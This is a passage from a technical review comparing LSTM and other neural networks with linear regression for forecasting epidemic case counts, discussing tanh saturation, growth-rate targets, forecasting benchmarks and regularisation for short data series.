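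For a small example, let cases grow at 0.10 a day and let the training data end at 1,000 cases. The curve $\hat y = 3{,}000\tanh(x/2{,}650)$, a network with a single tanh unit, fits the training range to within about 2%. Its forecasts then fall behind as cases double:

| Cases today | Cases tomorrow (same as the linear forecast) | Tanh forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 276 | 282 |
| 500 | 553 | 559 |
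| 1,000 | 1,105 | 1,081 |
| 2,000 | 2,210 | 1,914 |
| 4,000 | 4,421 | 2,721 |
| 8,000 | 8,841 | 2,986 |

After one doubling, the network's forecast is 13% too low. It predicts a fall from 2,000 cases to 1,914 while the outbreak is still growing by 10% a day. If each forecast becomes the next day's input, the forecasts level off at about 1,700 cases. A reader could easily mistake this plateau for a prediction that the epidemic will end.

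Hydrologists have measured this ceiling in LSTMs that forecast river flow from rainfall. For *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* (2024), Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each of 531 American river basins. Over ten years of test data, more than 6,000 daily flows were above the ceiling of their own basin's model, but only ten were above the ceiling of a single model trained on all the basins. The 6,000 flows were only about 0.3% of the test days, but record highs are far more common in a growing outbreak than in a river.

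An LSTM's actual limit can be lower than the formula suggests. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated a ceiling of 73 mm a day for an LSTM trained on 196 Swiss catchments, although its training data included a flow of 183 mm. They then fed it up to 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, and its output never exceeded 60 mm. Flattening by the tanh was part of the cause, but in many one-day events the input gate also kept the extreme rainfall out of the internal state, or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier information. Increasing the units from 64 to 256 raised the highest output to 75 mm, and adding American rivers to the training data raised it to 110 mm.

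High flows made up only about 0.01% of the Swiss training days, so training put little weight on fitting them. High counts are a larger share of most outbreak records, so an epidemic LSTM might reproduce its training peak better than these networks did, but its predictions would still have an upper limit.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have no such ceiling. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that a tanh network approaches a constant far from the training data, while a ReLU network approaches a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks become almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. That suits exponential growth if the line has the right slope.

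Xu and colleagues prove that a wide ReLU network learns the right slope for a linear target if it has enough training data and the inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or always negative. Case counts are never negative, and although subtracting the mean gives inputs of both signs, neighboring lags rise and fall together, so most combinations of high and low values are still missing. Linear regression needs only enough variation in the rows to determine its weights. The ReLU results may not carry over to similar but smoother activation functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELU units diverged on both sides of its training range, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

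Recurrent networks can be built without a ceiling. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) describes a simplified design without the tanh on its state. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) finds that recurrent networks fed their own recent values extrapolate fairly well if the recent past is a reliable guide. But extrapolating a periodic signal doesn't require predicting values higher than those seen in training.

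### Logs, differences and growth rates

A simpler remedy is to change what the model forecasts. If cases grow at 0.10 a day, these are the possible targets before and after a doubling:

| Target | At 1,000 cases today | At 2,000 cases today |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's cases | 1,105 | 2,210 |
| Log of tomorrow's cases | 7.01 | 7.70 |
| Change from today | 105 | 210 |
| Change in the log (growth rate) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

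Taking natural logs turns each doubling of cases into a step of 0.69, so the series leaves the training range much more slowly. Forecasting the change from today removes the fixed ceiling on cases, because the forecaster adds the network's output to the latest count. But the predicted change still has a ceiling, and during exponential growth the daily change doubles as fast as the cases do. The growth rate stays constant during exponential growth, so a network that predicts a growth rate of 0.10 at every step can forecast any number of cases, even though its tanh limits each output. The inputs must be transformed too, because large raw counts would still saturate the gates.

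*Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined two of these ideas to forecast American flu admissions. It took the fourth root of each admission rate, which shrinks a sixteenfold rise to a doubling, and trained decision-tree models to forecast the change from the last observed value. Decision trees, like tanh networks, cannot forecast a target outside the range they were trained on, so forecasting the change helps them too.

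Growth rates are noisy when counts are small. If a count of 10 varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3, the ratio of two such counts has a typical error of roughly 45%, compared with about 4.5% for counts of 1,000. Miikkulainen and colleagues reduced this noise by dividing each seven-day average by the previous one, and limited the growth factors used for training to between 0 and 2.

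### Small errors in the growth rate compound

If a forecaster overestimates the growth rate by $\delta$, the forecast for $K$ days ahead is too high by a factor of $e^{\delta K}$. With a true rate of 0.10 and an error of 0.02:

| Horizon | True growth in cases | Error if the rate is 0.02 too high | Error if it is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.35-fold | +6% | −6% |
| 7 days | 2.01-fold | +15% | −13% |
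| 14 days | 4.06-fold | +32% | −24% |
| 28 days | 16.4-fold | +75% | −43% |

If each day's count has an independent reporting error of about 30%, a straight line fitted to the logs of two weeks of counts estimates the daily growth rate with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error is 0.057 with one week of counts and 0.007 with four. *Estimating County-Level COVID-19 Exponential Growth Rates Using Generalized Random Forests* (2020) describes how a longer window gives a steadier estimate but is slower to detect an outbreak. A four-week fit also assumes that the growth rate stayed constant throughout.

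It usually has changed. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) lets the reproduction number follow a random walk. If the growth rate does the same, with daily steps whose standard deviation is $\tau$, the log of the forecast has an error with variance

$$\tau^2(1^2+2^2+\dots+K^2) = \tau^2\,\frac{K(K+1)(2K+1)}{6},$$

even if today's rate is known exactly. With $\tau = 0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.04 at three days and 0.32 at fourteen. A horizon not quite five times as long makes the typical error more than eight times as large. A network faces the same drift unless its inputs contain advance signs of it.

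Linear regression has a further problem at long horizons. The two-lag rule that is exact for both growth and decline needs ever larger weights, which amplify random errors in the counts:

| Horizon | Weight on today | Weight on yesterday | Amplification of independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.01 | −1.00 | 2.2 |
| 3 days | 4.10 | −3.04 | 5.1 |
| 14 days | 21.3 | −19.0 | 28.5 |

If each count has a random error of 5% of today's count, the 14-day forecast has an error of about 1.4 times today's count. On noisy data, least squares would produce smaller weights, which reduce the variance but no longer fit either growth or decline. The linear rule's low bias therefore helps mainly at short range, which is consistent with its poor scores beyond 20 days in the 71-country study.

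### Could a network have foreseen the turn?

New cases stop growing when $R_t$ falls below 1. A regression trained only on growth learns weights that continue it, so its forecasts keep rising past the peak. Few forecasters did much better in practice. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. The teams generally predicted too few cases when numbers were rising and too many when they were falling, and they predicted further increases most often at the peaks. During the growth phases of three waves, their 95% intervals contained the true value less than half the time.

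Data from the growth phase may not be enough to determine when an epidemic will peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model with a lockdown to Spanish data up to March 29, 2020. The model matched the past data well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Spain tightened its restrictions the next day, and active cases peaked around April 18. Growth had already been slowing in March, but a slowdown can lead either to a peak or to a new period of slower exponential growth. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on error-free simulated data, the growth phase was still compatible with widely different futures. Their result concerns mechanistic models, but a network given only the early curve also cannot learn to predict which outcome will follow if the same curve can precede either one.

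Weekday reporting is the easiest pattern to learn. If cases grow exponentially at a daily rate $r$ and each weekday has its own reporting factor, then $I_{t+1} = e^{7r}I_{t-6}$ exactly. A linear regression with a seven-day lag can therefore capture the pattern, but one with only three lags would miss it. Ten weeks of data contain ten weekends, which is enough for a network to learn the pattern too. The LSTM that Miikkulainen and colleagues trained on 21-day histories picked up the weekend dips in France and Spain.

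A model needs years of data to learn when epidemics turn with the seasons. At the start of the 2023–24 season, the American hospital series used by Ray and colleagues contained only one typical flu season. One of their models was a linear autoregression with eight lags and an input that rises toward Christmas week, so a linear rule can include a seasonal peak if the forecaster supplies its timing. A network could find the Christmas peak itself, but with one season of data it couldn't distinguish a yearly pattern from a one-off. Even the combined model, whose tree components also learned from longer flu records, wrongly forecast continued decline in several northern states before a second peak in late February or early March.

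An epidemic slows as infected people meet fewer others who can still catch the disease. To represent this, Miikkulainen and colleagues multiply the growth factor by $(P-y)/P$, where $P$ is the population and $y$ the number of recorded cases so far. This multiplier falls linearly as cases accumulate, so a linear regression that forecasts the growth factor could represent it too, with cumulative cases as an input. The slope is hard to estimate, however. When 1% of people are immune, transmission falls by only 1%, which is too little to detect in noisy counts. With $R = 1.3$ at the start, growth ends when about 23% are immune. A network trained on data from before then has hardly any evidence of the effect, and one trained on a full wave has a single example, in which restrictions may have caused part of the decline.

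A new variant can spread unnoticed while total cases fall. Suppose an old variant causes 1,000 cases a day and declines at a rate of 0.05 per day, while a new one causes 10 and grows at 0.10. The total falls for 26 days before rising. A two-lag linear rule could follow the sum of the two curves exactly, but nobody can estimate its weights until the new variant is large enough to affect the total. A network trained only on the total has the same problem. A network that also had genetic sequencing data might learn to use it as a warning, but only if its training data included one variant replacing another. In Lopez and colleagues' evaluation, forecasts were worst at the start of the Omicron wave. In the last set of forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published, in December 2021, the true counts fell outside the 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

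Policy changes can shift $R_t$ within days. *Estimating human-to-human transmissibility of hepatitis A virus in an outbreak*, a study of a Chinese elementary school, represents all the control measures as one drop in the reproduction number on a single date. The size of such a drop shows only in later cases. A network with restrictions among its inputs could learn their effect from many places that imposed them at different times, but a series with one lockdown contains only one example, or none if it ends before the lockdown.

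Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the missing examples. Only three of the 26 American models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people's behavior would change during the forecast period. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that most case forecasts did little more than extend the trend, but two microsimulation models, which simulate individual people, predicted the 2021 downturn in Poland. The teams behind both models relied heavily on what had happened after earlier restrictions in Poland.

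## How much data does a recurrent network need to catch up?

A recurrent network's variance shrinks as its training series gets longer, so with a long enough series it should forecast better than a linear model that is slightly wrong. Researchers have looked for this length by extending the same series step by step and by comparing datasets of different lengths.

### Learning curves on 90 series

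In the 2018 comparison by Makridakis and colleagues, simple statistical methods beat most machine-learning methods on short monthly series, both one month ahead and over longer horizons. The machine-learning methods included an MLP and an LSTM.

To test their explanation that the series were too short, Cerqueira and colleagues used learning curves, which plot a model's accuracy against the amount of training data. They took 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, each with at least 1,000 observations, and cut them all to 1,000. They fitted ten methods to the first 18 observations of each series, forecast the 19th, then added that observation to the training data and repeated this until the end of the series. At each training length, they ranked the methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

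The statistical methods performed better with small training sets, up to at least 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the 2018 comparison. The machine-learning methods overtook them as the training data grew further. Cerqueira and colleagues give no exact crossover point, and it can't be read precisely from their curves, which are smoothed over 50 observations. In epidemic data, 144 observations equal twelve years of monthly reports, less than three years of weekly reports or less than five months of daily reports.

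Cerqueira and colleagues tested no neural networks, so their results don't compare linear regression with LSTMs. Their machine-learning group included a penalized linear regression on the last ten values. The best method for forecasting one step ahead, also in that group, switches between several linear regressions according to a set of rules. Its average rank over all lengths was 5.11, against 5.26 for ARIMA and 5.54 for the penalized regression. Ten equally good methods would each average 5.5, so the differences were small.

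For forecasts of the next 18 steps, the machine-learning methods caught up but did not take a clear lead, even with close to 1,000 observations. ARIMA had the best average rank (4.77), and the penalized regression (4.97) ranked better than a random forest (5.74), which averages many decision trees. So a crossover found for next-day forecasts may not apply to forecasts several weeks ahead.

### Linear models on much longer records

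Linear models can also do well on series with many thousands of observations. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues tested whether transformers were useful for forecasting by comparing them with DLinear and NLinear, two models with a single linear layer. According to Toner and Darlow, the linear models matched the transformers and sometimes beat them. They also beat them on the influenza-like illness (ILI) series in the standard benchmark collection.

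DLinear looks more elaborate than linear regression. It splits the recent values $\mathbf{x}$ into a moving average $D\mathbf{x}$ and a remainder $\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{x}$, multiplies each part by its own weights and adds the results. But Toner and Darlow show that the two sets of weights, $B$ and $C$, combine into one:

$$B(\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{x}) + CD\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} = (B-BD+CD)\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} .$$

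Setting $B = C = A$ gives $A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$, which can represent any linear regression. On a single series, DLinear can therefore produce the same forecasts as linear regression on lags, though its stepwise training may not find the same weights.

The ILI result is weak evidence about outbreaks, because the benchmark uses one national series and forecasts 24 to 60 weeks ahead. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* that this design leaves few independent test periods and that health agencies need forecasts for the next few weeks.

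Transformers have also improved since 2023. *OLinear* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ten datasets or groups of datasets, covering subjects such as electricity, weather and road traffic. iTransformer, a newer design, had a lower squared error than DLinear on all but the small exchange-rate dataset. The paper's own model beat iTransformer on nine of the ten. That model consists mostly of linear layers, but it is not a linear regression because it has a curved function between two of them. With enough data, flexible models can therefore beat plain linear ones, though these results concern transformers, not LSTMs.

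### Forty epidemic datasets

Panja and colleagues ran 15 models on the 40 EpiCastBench datasets, the longest of which covers 2,088 weeks of measles in the United States. The short horizon was 7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months, depending on whether the data were daily, weekly or monthly, and the longest was 30 days, 12 weeks or 24 months. Each model used the last 24 values to forecast the next 12. They trained the models that needed it for 50 passes through the data, using a single random seed, and left all other settings at the software's defaults.

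One of the error measures is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a model's average miss by the average change from one observation to the next in the training data. These are the average ranks of eight of the models at the short horizon, where 1 is best and 15 is worst:

| Model | Rank by MASE | Rank by average miss in cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 2.04 | 2.54 |
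| TimesFM (foundation model) | 2.43 | 3.44 |
| KAN (network that learns its own curves) | 5.66 | 5.27 |
| Random forest | 6.04 | 8.39 |
| XGBoost | 6.28 | 8.17 |
| DLinear | 8.79 | 7.44 |
| LSTM | 9.35 | 9.80 |
| "Naive" | 10.29 | 12.37 |

The two foundation models, pretrained on large collections of other time series, performed best at every horizon. Their advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros. In the Chilean COVID-19 data, which cover 97 days and are 71% zeros, forecasts from the foundation model Chronos-2 were off by an average of 2.9 cases a day, compared with 1.4 for DeepAR, a network built from LSTM cells.

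If the LSTM needed only more data to catch up, it should beat DLinear more often on the longer datasets. The benchmark's detailed results don't show this. Counting which of the two had the smaller average miss in cases at the short horizon gives:

| Observations per series | Datasets | DLinear better | LSTM better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 to 500 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| More than 500 | 17 | 11 | 6 |

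The LSTM won more than half of the comparisons on the shortest datasets and about a third on the longest. The extremes show no crossover either:

| Dataset | Observations | DLinear, MASE | LSTM, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 months | 1.451 | 8.404 |
| COVID-19, Spain | 65 days | 0.579 | 0.317 |
| Chikungunya, Brazil | 72 months | 78.214 | 0.640 |
| COVID-19, Italy | 1,542 days | 0.023 | 0.093 |
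| COVID-19, Czech Republic | 1,542 days | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Measles, United States | 2,088 weeks | 43.667 | 12.640 |

Some of these scores are misleading. DLinear's 78.2 in Brazil is an average over states, and a state where cases barely changed during training has a tiny denominator, so even a modest miss produces a huge score. Measured in cases, DLinear missed by an average of 97 a month and the LSTM by 21. In Spain, the ranking reverses when errors are measured in cases, with DLinear missing by 15.5 a day and the LSTM by 18.5. The tiny Czech scores come from a test week after the pandemic, when there were hardly any cases to forecast. On the measles data, the LSTM's average miss was a third of DLinear's but slightly worse than the "Naive" baseline's.

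### Why the LSTM forecast almost no cases

The LSTM's failure on Chinese tuberculosis doesn't look like overfitting. Panja and colleagues also report a symmetric percentage error, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the true value. This error reaches its maximum of 200% when a model forecasts zero cases but some occur. The LSTM scored 199.9%, which corresponds to forecasts of about 1/4,000 of the true count, or half a case in a province that reported 2,000.

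A likely explanation is that the network received raw counts and trained too little to reach their scale. Setting aside six months for testing leaves 54 months, enough for only 19 windows of 24 inputs and 12 targets. If all 19 fit in one batch, 50 passes amount to 50 updates. At its usual learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves each weight by only about 0.001 per update. An LSTM's outputs are bounded, so its forecast can't rise from near zero to 2,000 unless its final weights become large. DLinear multiplies the counts directly by its weights, so its forecasts start on roughly the right scale.

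A model that forecasts almost no cases can also score well if the true counts are low. In the Brazilian chikungunya data, the LSTM's symmetric error was 189%, so most of its forecasts were again close to zero. Counts happened to be low in the test months, and the LSTM had a smaller average error than even Chronos-2 (21 cases against 54). Its success on this short series is no better evidence of how much data an LSTM needs than its failure in China.

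DLinear also had little data to learn from. A linear regression on 24 lags has 25 weights for each month it forecasts, more than the 19 windows available for Chinese tuberculosis. At the 24-month horizon, the remaining 36 months contain only one window. Panja and colleagues still found that DLinear, random forest and XGBoost outperformed the more complex models on that dataset at that horizon. A regression with two or three lags would have had many more windows for each weight, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

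The "Naive" baseline in EpiCastBench may also be mislabeled. Panja and colleagues describe it as repeating the last observation, but its errors are far too large for that. On the Czech data, its error was 217.2 cases a day when they held back the last week, compared with about one for DLinear, and 218.1 when they held back two weeks. Forecasting the average of the whole record would produce this pattern. Training on 1,528 days instead of 1,535 raises that average by 0.46% if the seven dropped days had almost no cases, and the baseline's error rose by 0.44%. EpiCastBench therefore probably has no persistence baseline, and beating its "Naive" model is weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

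### Twenty years of flu in ten regions

Jafari and colleagues gave their LSTM a much better chance, with about twenty years of weekly ILI data, or about 1,000 observations, for each of the ten US federal health regions. Their models forecast one to four weeks ahead, and each region's test period came after its training period. They adjusted each region's data to a common scale using only the training period, and averaged the scores over at least five runs.

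The LSTM was trained in two ways, as an iterated forecaster and as a direct one. An iterated forecaster learns to predict only the next week. To look further ahead, it treats its own forecast as data and predicts another week from that. A direct forecaster learns to predict all four weeks from the data available today. Linear regression can work either way, and the 71-country study used it for direct forecasts, with a separate regression for each horizon.

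Suppose that, at a certain point in a season, cases usually grow by 20% in the next week and 10% in the week after, stay level for a week, and then fall by 10%. After four weeks, there are 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.0 × 0.9 ≈ 1.19 times as many cases. A direct forecaster can learn that ratio from past seasons. An iterated rule that has learned only the first step applies 20% growth four times and forecasts 2.07 times as many. An iterated model with more lags might learn the slowdown, but errors in each forecast would still carry into the next. The direct approach also has drawbacks, since longer horizons leave fewer training rows and one network has to fit several targets at once.

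These are the average squared errors:

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| LSTM, iterated | 0.121 | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
| LSTM, direct | 0.145 | 0.350 | 0.564 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

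The iterated LSTM was more accurate than the direct LSTM one week ahead, but the direct LSTM was more accurate at every longer horizon. Both performed similarly to PatchTST, a transformer that processes the series in short segments. Jafari and colleagues' own model, MultiFoundationCore, which combines the forecasts of several other models, performed best.

On average, the direct LSTM's squared error was less than half of ARIMA's, but this ARIMA was a nearly minimal model. It used one lag and a constant, and Jafari and colleagues fitted it to only the latest 104 weeks, while the LSTM could learn from the whole training record. When two years include both rises and falls, the fitted weight on the last value is usually a little below 1, so the forecasts drift back toward the average, even at the start of a season when cases are rising quickly. A single lag also gives the model no information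 about whether cases are rising or falling.

Even so, this model tied with the direct LSTM one week ahead. A one-lag rule with a weight near 1 is almost persistence, so the direct LSTM may have had no advantage over persistence at that horizon, even with twenty years of data. At four weeks, the LSTM did much better, with an r² of about 0.69 against 0.17 for the one-lag model. It is unknown how much of that advantage would remain against a linear regression with several lags, fitted separately for each horizon and trained on all ten regions. Neither this study nor EpiCastBench includes plain linear regression on lags.

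The LSTM also ranks differently in the two benchmarks on nearly the same data. On EpiCastBench's American influenza dataset, which covers 1,200 weeks in ten regions, the LSTM had a MASE of 7.49, worse than DLinear (4.90), XGBoost (2.35) and Chronos-2 (1.22). In Jafari and colleagues' test, the LSTM clearly beat every version of Chronos they tried, the best of which had an average squared error of 0.683. Those versions predate Chronos-2, and the two tests measure flu differently, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But EpiCastBench's LSTM again forecast far too few cases, with a symmetric error of 180%. How researchers scaled the data and trained the network probably mattered more here than the length of the record.

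Even with twenty years of data, the LSTM did not forecast new places well. When Jafari and colleagues trained on some regions and tested on others, its average squared error was 0.609, compared with 0.449 for PatchTST. Hong and Baker's LSTM for RSV also lost much of its accuracy in states outside its training data. Ten regions give a network few examples of how places differ, however many weeks of data each region has.

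### Did pretraining replace some of the missing data?

Jafari and colleagues also pretrained two transformers on other series before training them on ILI. These are the average squared errors over the four weeks:

| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Flu hospital admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4, about 100,000 series from many fields | 0.415 | 0.443 |
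| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic in California | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Pretraining reduced PatchTST's error by 4% to 6%, mostly in forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Jafari and colleagues conclude that it helps most when the pretraining data come from a process related to flu, but only the hospital data support this. Road traffic data helped PatchTST almost as much as COVID-19 death data did, and the death data made iTransformer less accurate while the traffic data helped it slightly.

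The hospital result may also be too good because the pretraining data overlapped with the test period. Retraining PatchTST every 200 weeks gave the same score as never retraining it, while retraining every 100 weeks improved the score. The test period therefore probably lasted between 100 and 200 weeks. The hospital series covers only about the last three flu seasons, so much of it must fall within that period. Jafari and colleagues describe their data handling as free of leaks, but cutting off the hospital data before the test began would have left little for pretraining. The M4 and traffic results don't have this problem, and they suggest that the general benefit of pretraining is real but small when a model already has twenty years of flu data.

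### Three years against twenty

The most direct evidence on the length of the record comes from a model called the Temporal Fusion Transformer, or TFT, which combines an LSTM with a transformer's attention mechanism. Jafari and colleagues trained it on either three or twenty years of ILI data and tested it on the last six months of the record. They also tried adding hospital admissions as a second input:

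| Training data | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of ILI | 0.077 | 0.436 | 0.783 | 1.036 | 0.583 |
| 3 years of ILI, plus hospital admissions | 0.085 | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.810 | 0.486 |
| 20 years of ILI | 0.099 | 0.312 | 0.554 | 0.746 | 0.428 |

Training on twenty years of data instead of three reduced the average error by 27%. For forecasts one week ahead, however, the model trained on three years did better. This could be chance, because the test covers only half a year and flu seasons in different regions tend to rise and fall together. Or recent data may be enough to learn how one week follows another, while older data reflect different viruses and different habits of visiting doctors. Forecasting several weeks ahead requires learning how seasons unfold, and three years contain only about three seasons.

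Adding hospital admissions to the three-year record gave the model a second signal about the current season. This closed more than 60% of the gap in average error with the model trained on seventeen additional past years. The number of observations doesn't reflect this improvement, because both three-year models had equally long records.

Jafari and colleagues had only about three years of data for their other target, hospital admissions for flu. Expecting their standard LSTM to be too large, they added a version with only a few units, which they call TinyLSTM. These are the squared errors on a normalized scale:

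| Model | 1 week | 4 weeks | Average | Average with ILI data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLSTM | 0.00005 | 0.00611 | 0.00262 | 0.00237 |
| TFT | 0.00008 | 0.00758 | 0.00320 | 0.00295 |
| LSTM | 0.00086 | 0.00641 | 0.00329 | 0.00269 |
| iTransformer | 0.00007 | 0.00818 | 0.00345 | 0.00344 |
| PatchTST | 0.00007 | 0.00859 | 0.00361 | 0.00343 |

The standard LSTM has two layers of 128 units, with about 198,000 weights excluding its output layers. Ten regions with three years of weekly data provide about 1,560 observations. An LSTM layer of eight units with one input would have 320 weights.

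TinyLSTM's average squared error was 20% lower than the standard LSTM's, so its typical error was about 11% smaller. The difference was greatest for forecasts one week ahead, where the standard LSTM had 17 times the squared error, and almost disappeared at four weeks. The standard LSTM seems to have failed mainly at the easy part of the task, staying close to the latest value. With ILI data as an extra input, it did nearly as well as TinyLSTM did without them.

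Three years of data can be enough for a small LSTM to beat several transformers. The hospital test doesn't show whether that is also enough to beat linear regression, because Jafari and colleagues included neither a linear model nor persistence.

### Is there a general threshold?

A simple calculation shows why a single number is unlikely. Suppose a linear model has a squared bias of $b^2$ and almost no variance. A network has no bias, and its forecasts have a variance of $v$ when it trains on $n_0$ independent rows. If that variance falls in proportion to the number of rows, the two models have equal errors at

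$$n^* = n_0\,\frac{v}{b^2} .$$

In the earlier invented example, persistence had a bias of 5 cases (25 when squared) and the network had a variance of 64, so the network would need a record about 64/25, or 2.6, times as long to catch up. If the linear model's bias were 2 cases, the network would need 16 times as much data. During steady exponential growth, when linear regression has no bias, the network would never catch up. The amount of data needed depends on the linear model's bias, which changes with the disease, the forecast horizon and the phase of the epidemic.

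A longer forecast horizon can increase or decrease the amount of data a network needs to catch up. It usually makes a simple linear rule less accurate, which favors the network, but it also makes the network's forecasts more variable. Jafari and colleagues' direct LSTM tied with a one-lag model at one week and was far more accurate at four. In Cerqueira and colleagues' tests, the flexible methods lost their lead when forecasting 18 steps instead of one, perhaps because their forecasts were iterated.

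Adding data from more places does not always improve forecasts either. *SpatialEpiBench* (2026) compares 11 models that use information about which regions border each other with three that forecast each series on its own. On its 11 epidemic forecasting tasks, many of the spatial models forecast poorly despite having that information. Models often underestimated outbreaks or missed them entirely, and zeros and outliers in the data made forecasts much worse.

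No study supports a general threshold for how much data an LSTM needs to catch up with linear regression. For a single series, caution about using an LSTM is reasonable below about 150 observations, because simple statistical methods did better up to at least 144 observations in the learning curves. However, those curves don't include neural networks or show other methods overtaking the simple ones at 150. For seasonal flu, a few years of data from several regions can be enough to train a small LSTM, and twenty years can be enough for a larger one, but neither amount marks the point where an LSTM overtakes a well-fitted linear regression.

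Finding how much data an LSTM needs to catch up would require learning curves measured on epidemic data. A researcher would fit persistence, a regression with a few lags and a small, properly scaled LSTM to the same outbreaks, then refit them with each new week of data. A natural place to start would be IDOBE, an outbreak forecasting benchmark that Adiga and colleagues published in 2026. According to *SpatialEpiBench*, it has 13 datasets, focuses on outbreaks and repeats its tests as time moves forward.

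## What can make a recurrent network work on a short series?

A short record leaves most of an LSTM's weights undetermined, so much of its forecast depends on chance. A forecaster can reduce this dependence by restricting the network, for example by giving it fewer units. Most other remedies add information from outside the record, taken from outbreaks elsewhere, epidemiology or simulated epidemics. Linear regression can use much of this information too, but it often has less to gain because its variance is already low.

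### Restricting the network

The most direct restriction is to use fewer units, which helped the LSTM that forecast flu admissions from three years of data. Weight decay keeps all the units but penalizes large weights, so training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

A weight stays large only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Ridge regression uses the same penalty. In the earlier example with ten inputs and 33 rows, the expected error was 1.45σ². The best penalty would cut it to about 1.28σ² if the inputs explain as much of the variance as the noise does. With three inputs, the expected error is only 1.10σ² without a penalty, so adding one would help little.

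This penalty pulls the forecast toward a constant if the model predicts raw counts, but toward the latest count if the model predicts the change from that count. The latest count is a much better guess during an outbreak, so predicting the change helps both linear regression and the LSTM.

Dropout sets a random share of the units' outputs to zero at each training step and scales up the rest, so the network can't rely on any single unit. Linear regression has a close equivalent. Dropping each input with probability $d$ and scaling up the others adds, on average,

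$$\frac{d}{1-d}\sum_j w_j^2\sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

to the sum of squared errors, which is a ridge penalty that falls more heavily on large inputs.

Wang, Chen and Marathe (2020), in *TDEFSI*, used dropout to measure uncertainty in an LSTM that forecasts flu. They left it on while forecasting and measured the spread of 20 forecasts, so their test doesn't show whether dropout made the forecasts more accurate. They did test a penalty on negative case forecasts, and errors were lowest at a penalty strength of 1 in both states they studied, Virginia and New Jersey. At 10 or more, the restriction was so strong that it replaced variance with bias, and the network forecast a nearly flat line, probably because the penalty had shrunk its weights toward zero.

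Stopping training based on validation loss requires validation data that differ from the training data. Miikkulainen and colleagues held back a random 10% of their rows, stopped training after 20 passes without improvement on those rows, and restored the best weights. But neighboring rows share 20 of their 21 days of history, so a network that memorized its training rows could still do well on the validation rows. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by validating on 150 whole simulated flu seasons that the network had not trained on.

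Averaging over seeds is the safest of these devices. For $m$ networks trained from different random starts,

$$\Big|\frac{1}{m}\sum_k \hat y_k - y\Big| \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_k |\hat y_k - y| ,$$

so the averaged forecast never misses by more than the networks do on average. The gain can be large when runs disagree. For the MLP in Miikkulainen and colleagues' test, the standard deviation of the two-week error between runs was about 3.9, larger than the average error of 2.47. With runs that wild, the median forecast is safer than the mean. Linear regression gains nothing from averaging over seeds.

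### Training on many places at once

Pooled training adds both more rows and outbreaks at other stages. In March 2020, a country in its first weeks of growth had no decline in its data, but China's data already included one. Miikkulainen and colleagues point out that an epidemic reaches different places at different times, so a model can learn from the places affected earlier.

Differences between places can cancel this benefit. Suppose a forecaster estimates each place's growth rate with a standard error of $s$, and the true rates differ between places with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $M$ places and independent errors, the expected squared errors for one place are

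$$\underbrace{s^2}_{\text{own data only}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\tau^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\Big)+\frac{s^2}{M}}_{\text{average over all places}} .$$

The average is better whenever $\tau$ is smaller than $s$, however many places there are. In the earlier example, two weeks of noisy counts gave a standard error of 0.02 and four weeks gave 0.007. If the true rates differ by about 0.01, pooling is better after two weeks and worse after four.

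Partial pooling combines a place's own estimate with the estimate from all the places. With many places, the best weight on a place's own estimate is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, which is 0.20 after two weeks in this example and 0.67 after four. Linear regression can use this weighting directly, and a network can approximate it by training on all the places and then briefly on one of them. The calculation doesn't favor the network, which is why the pooled LSTM's lead over separate regressions in the American and Russian data was hard to interpret.

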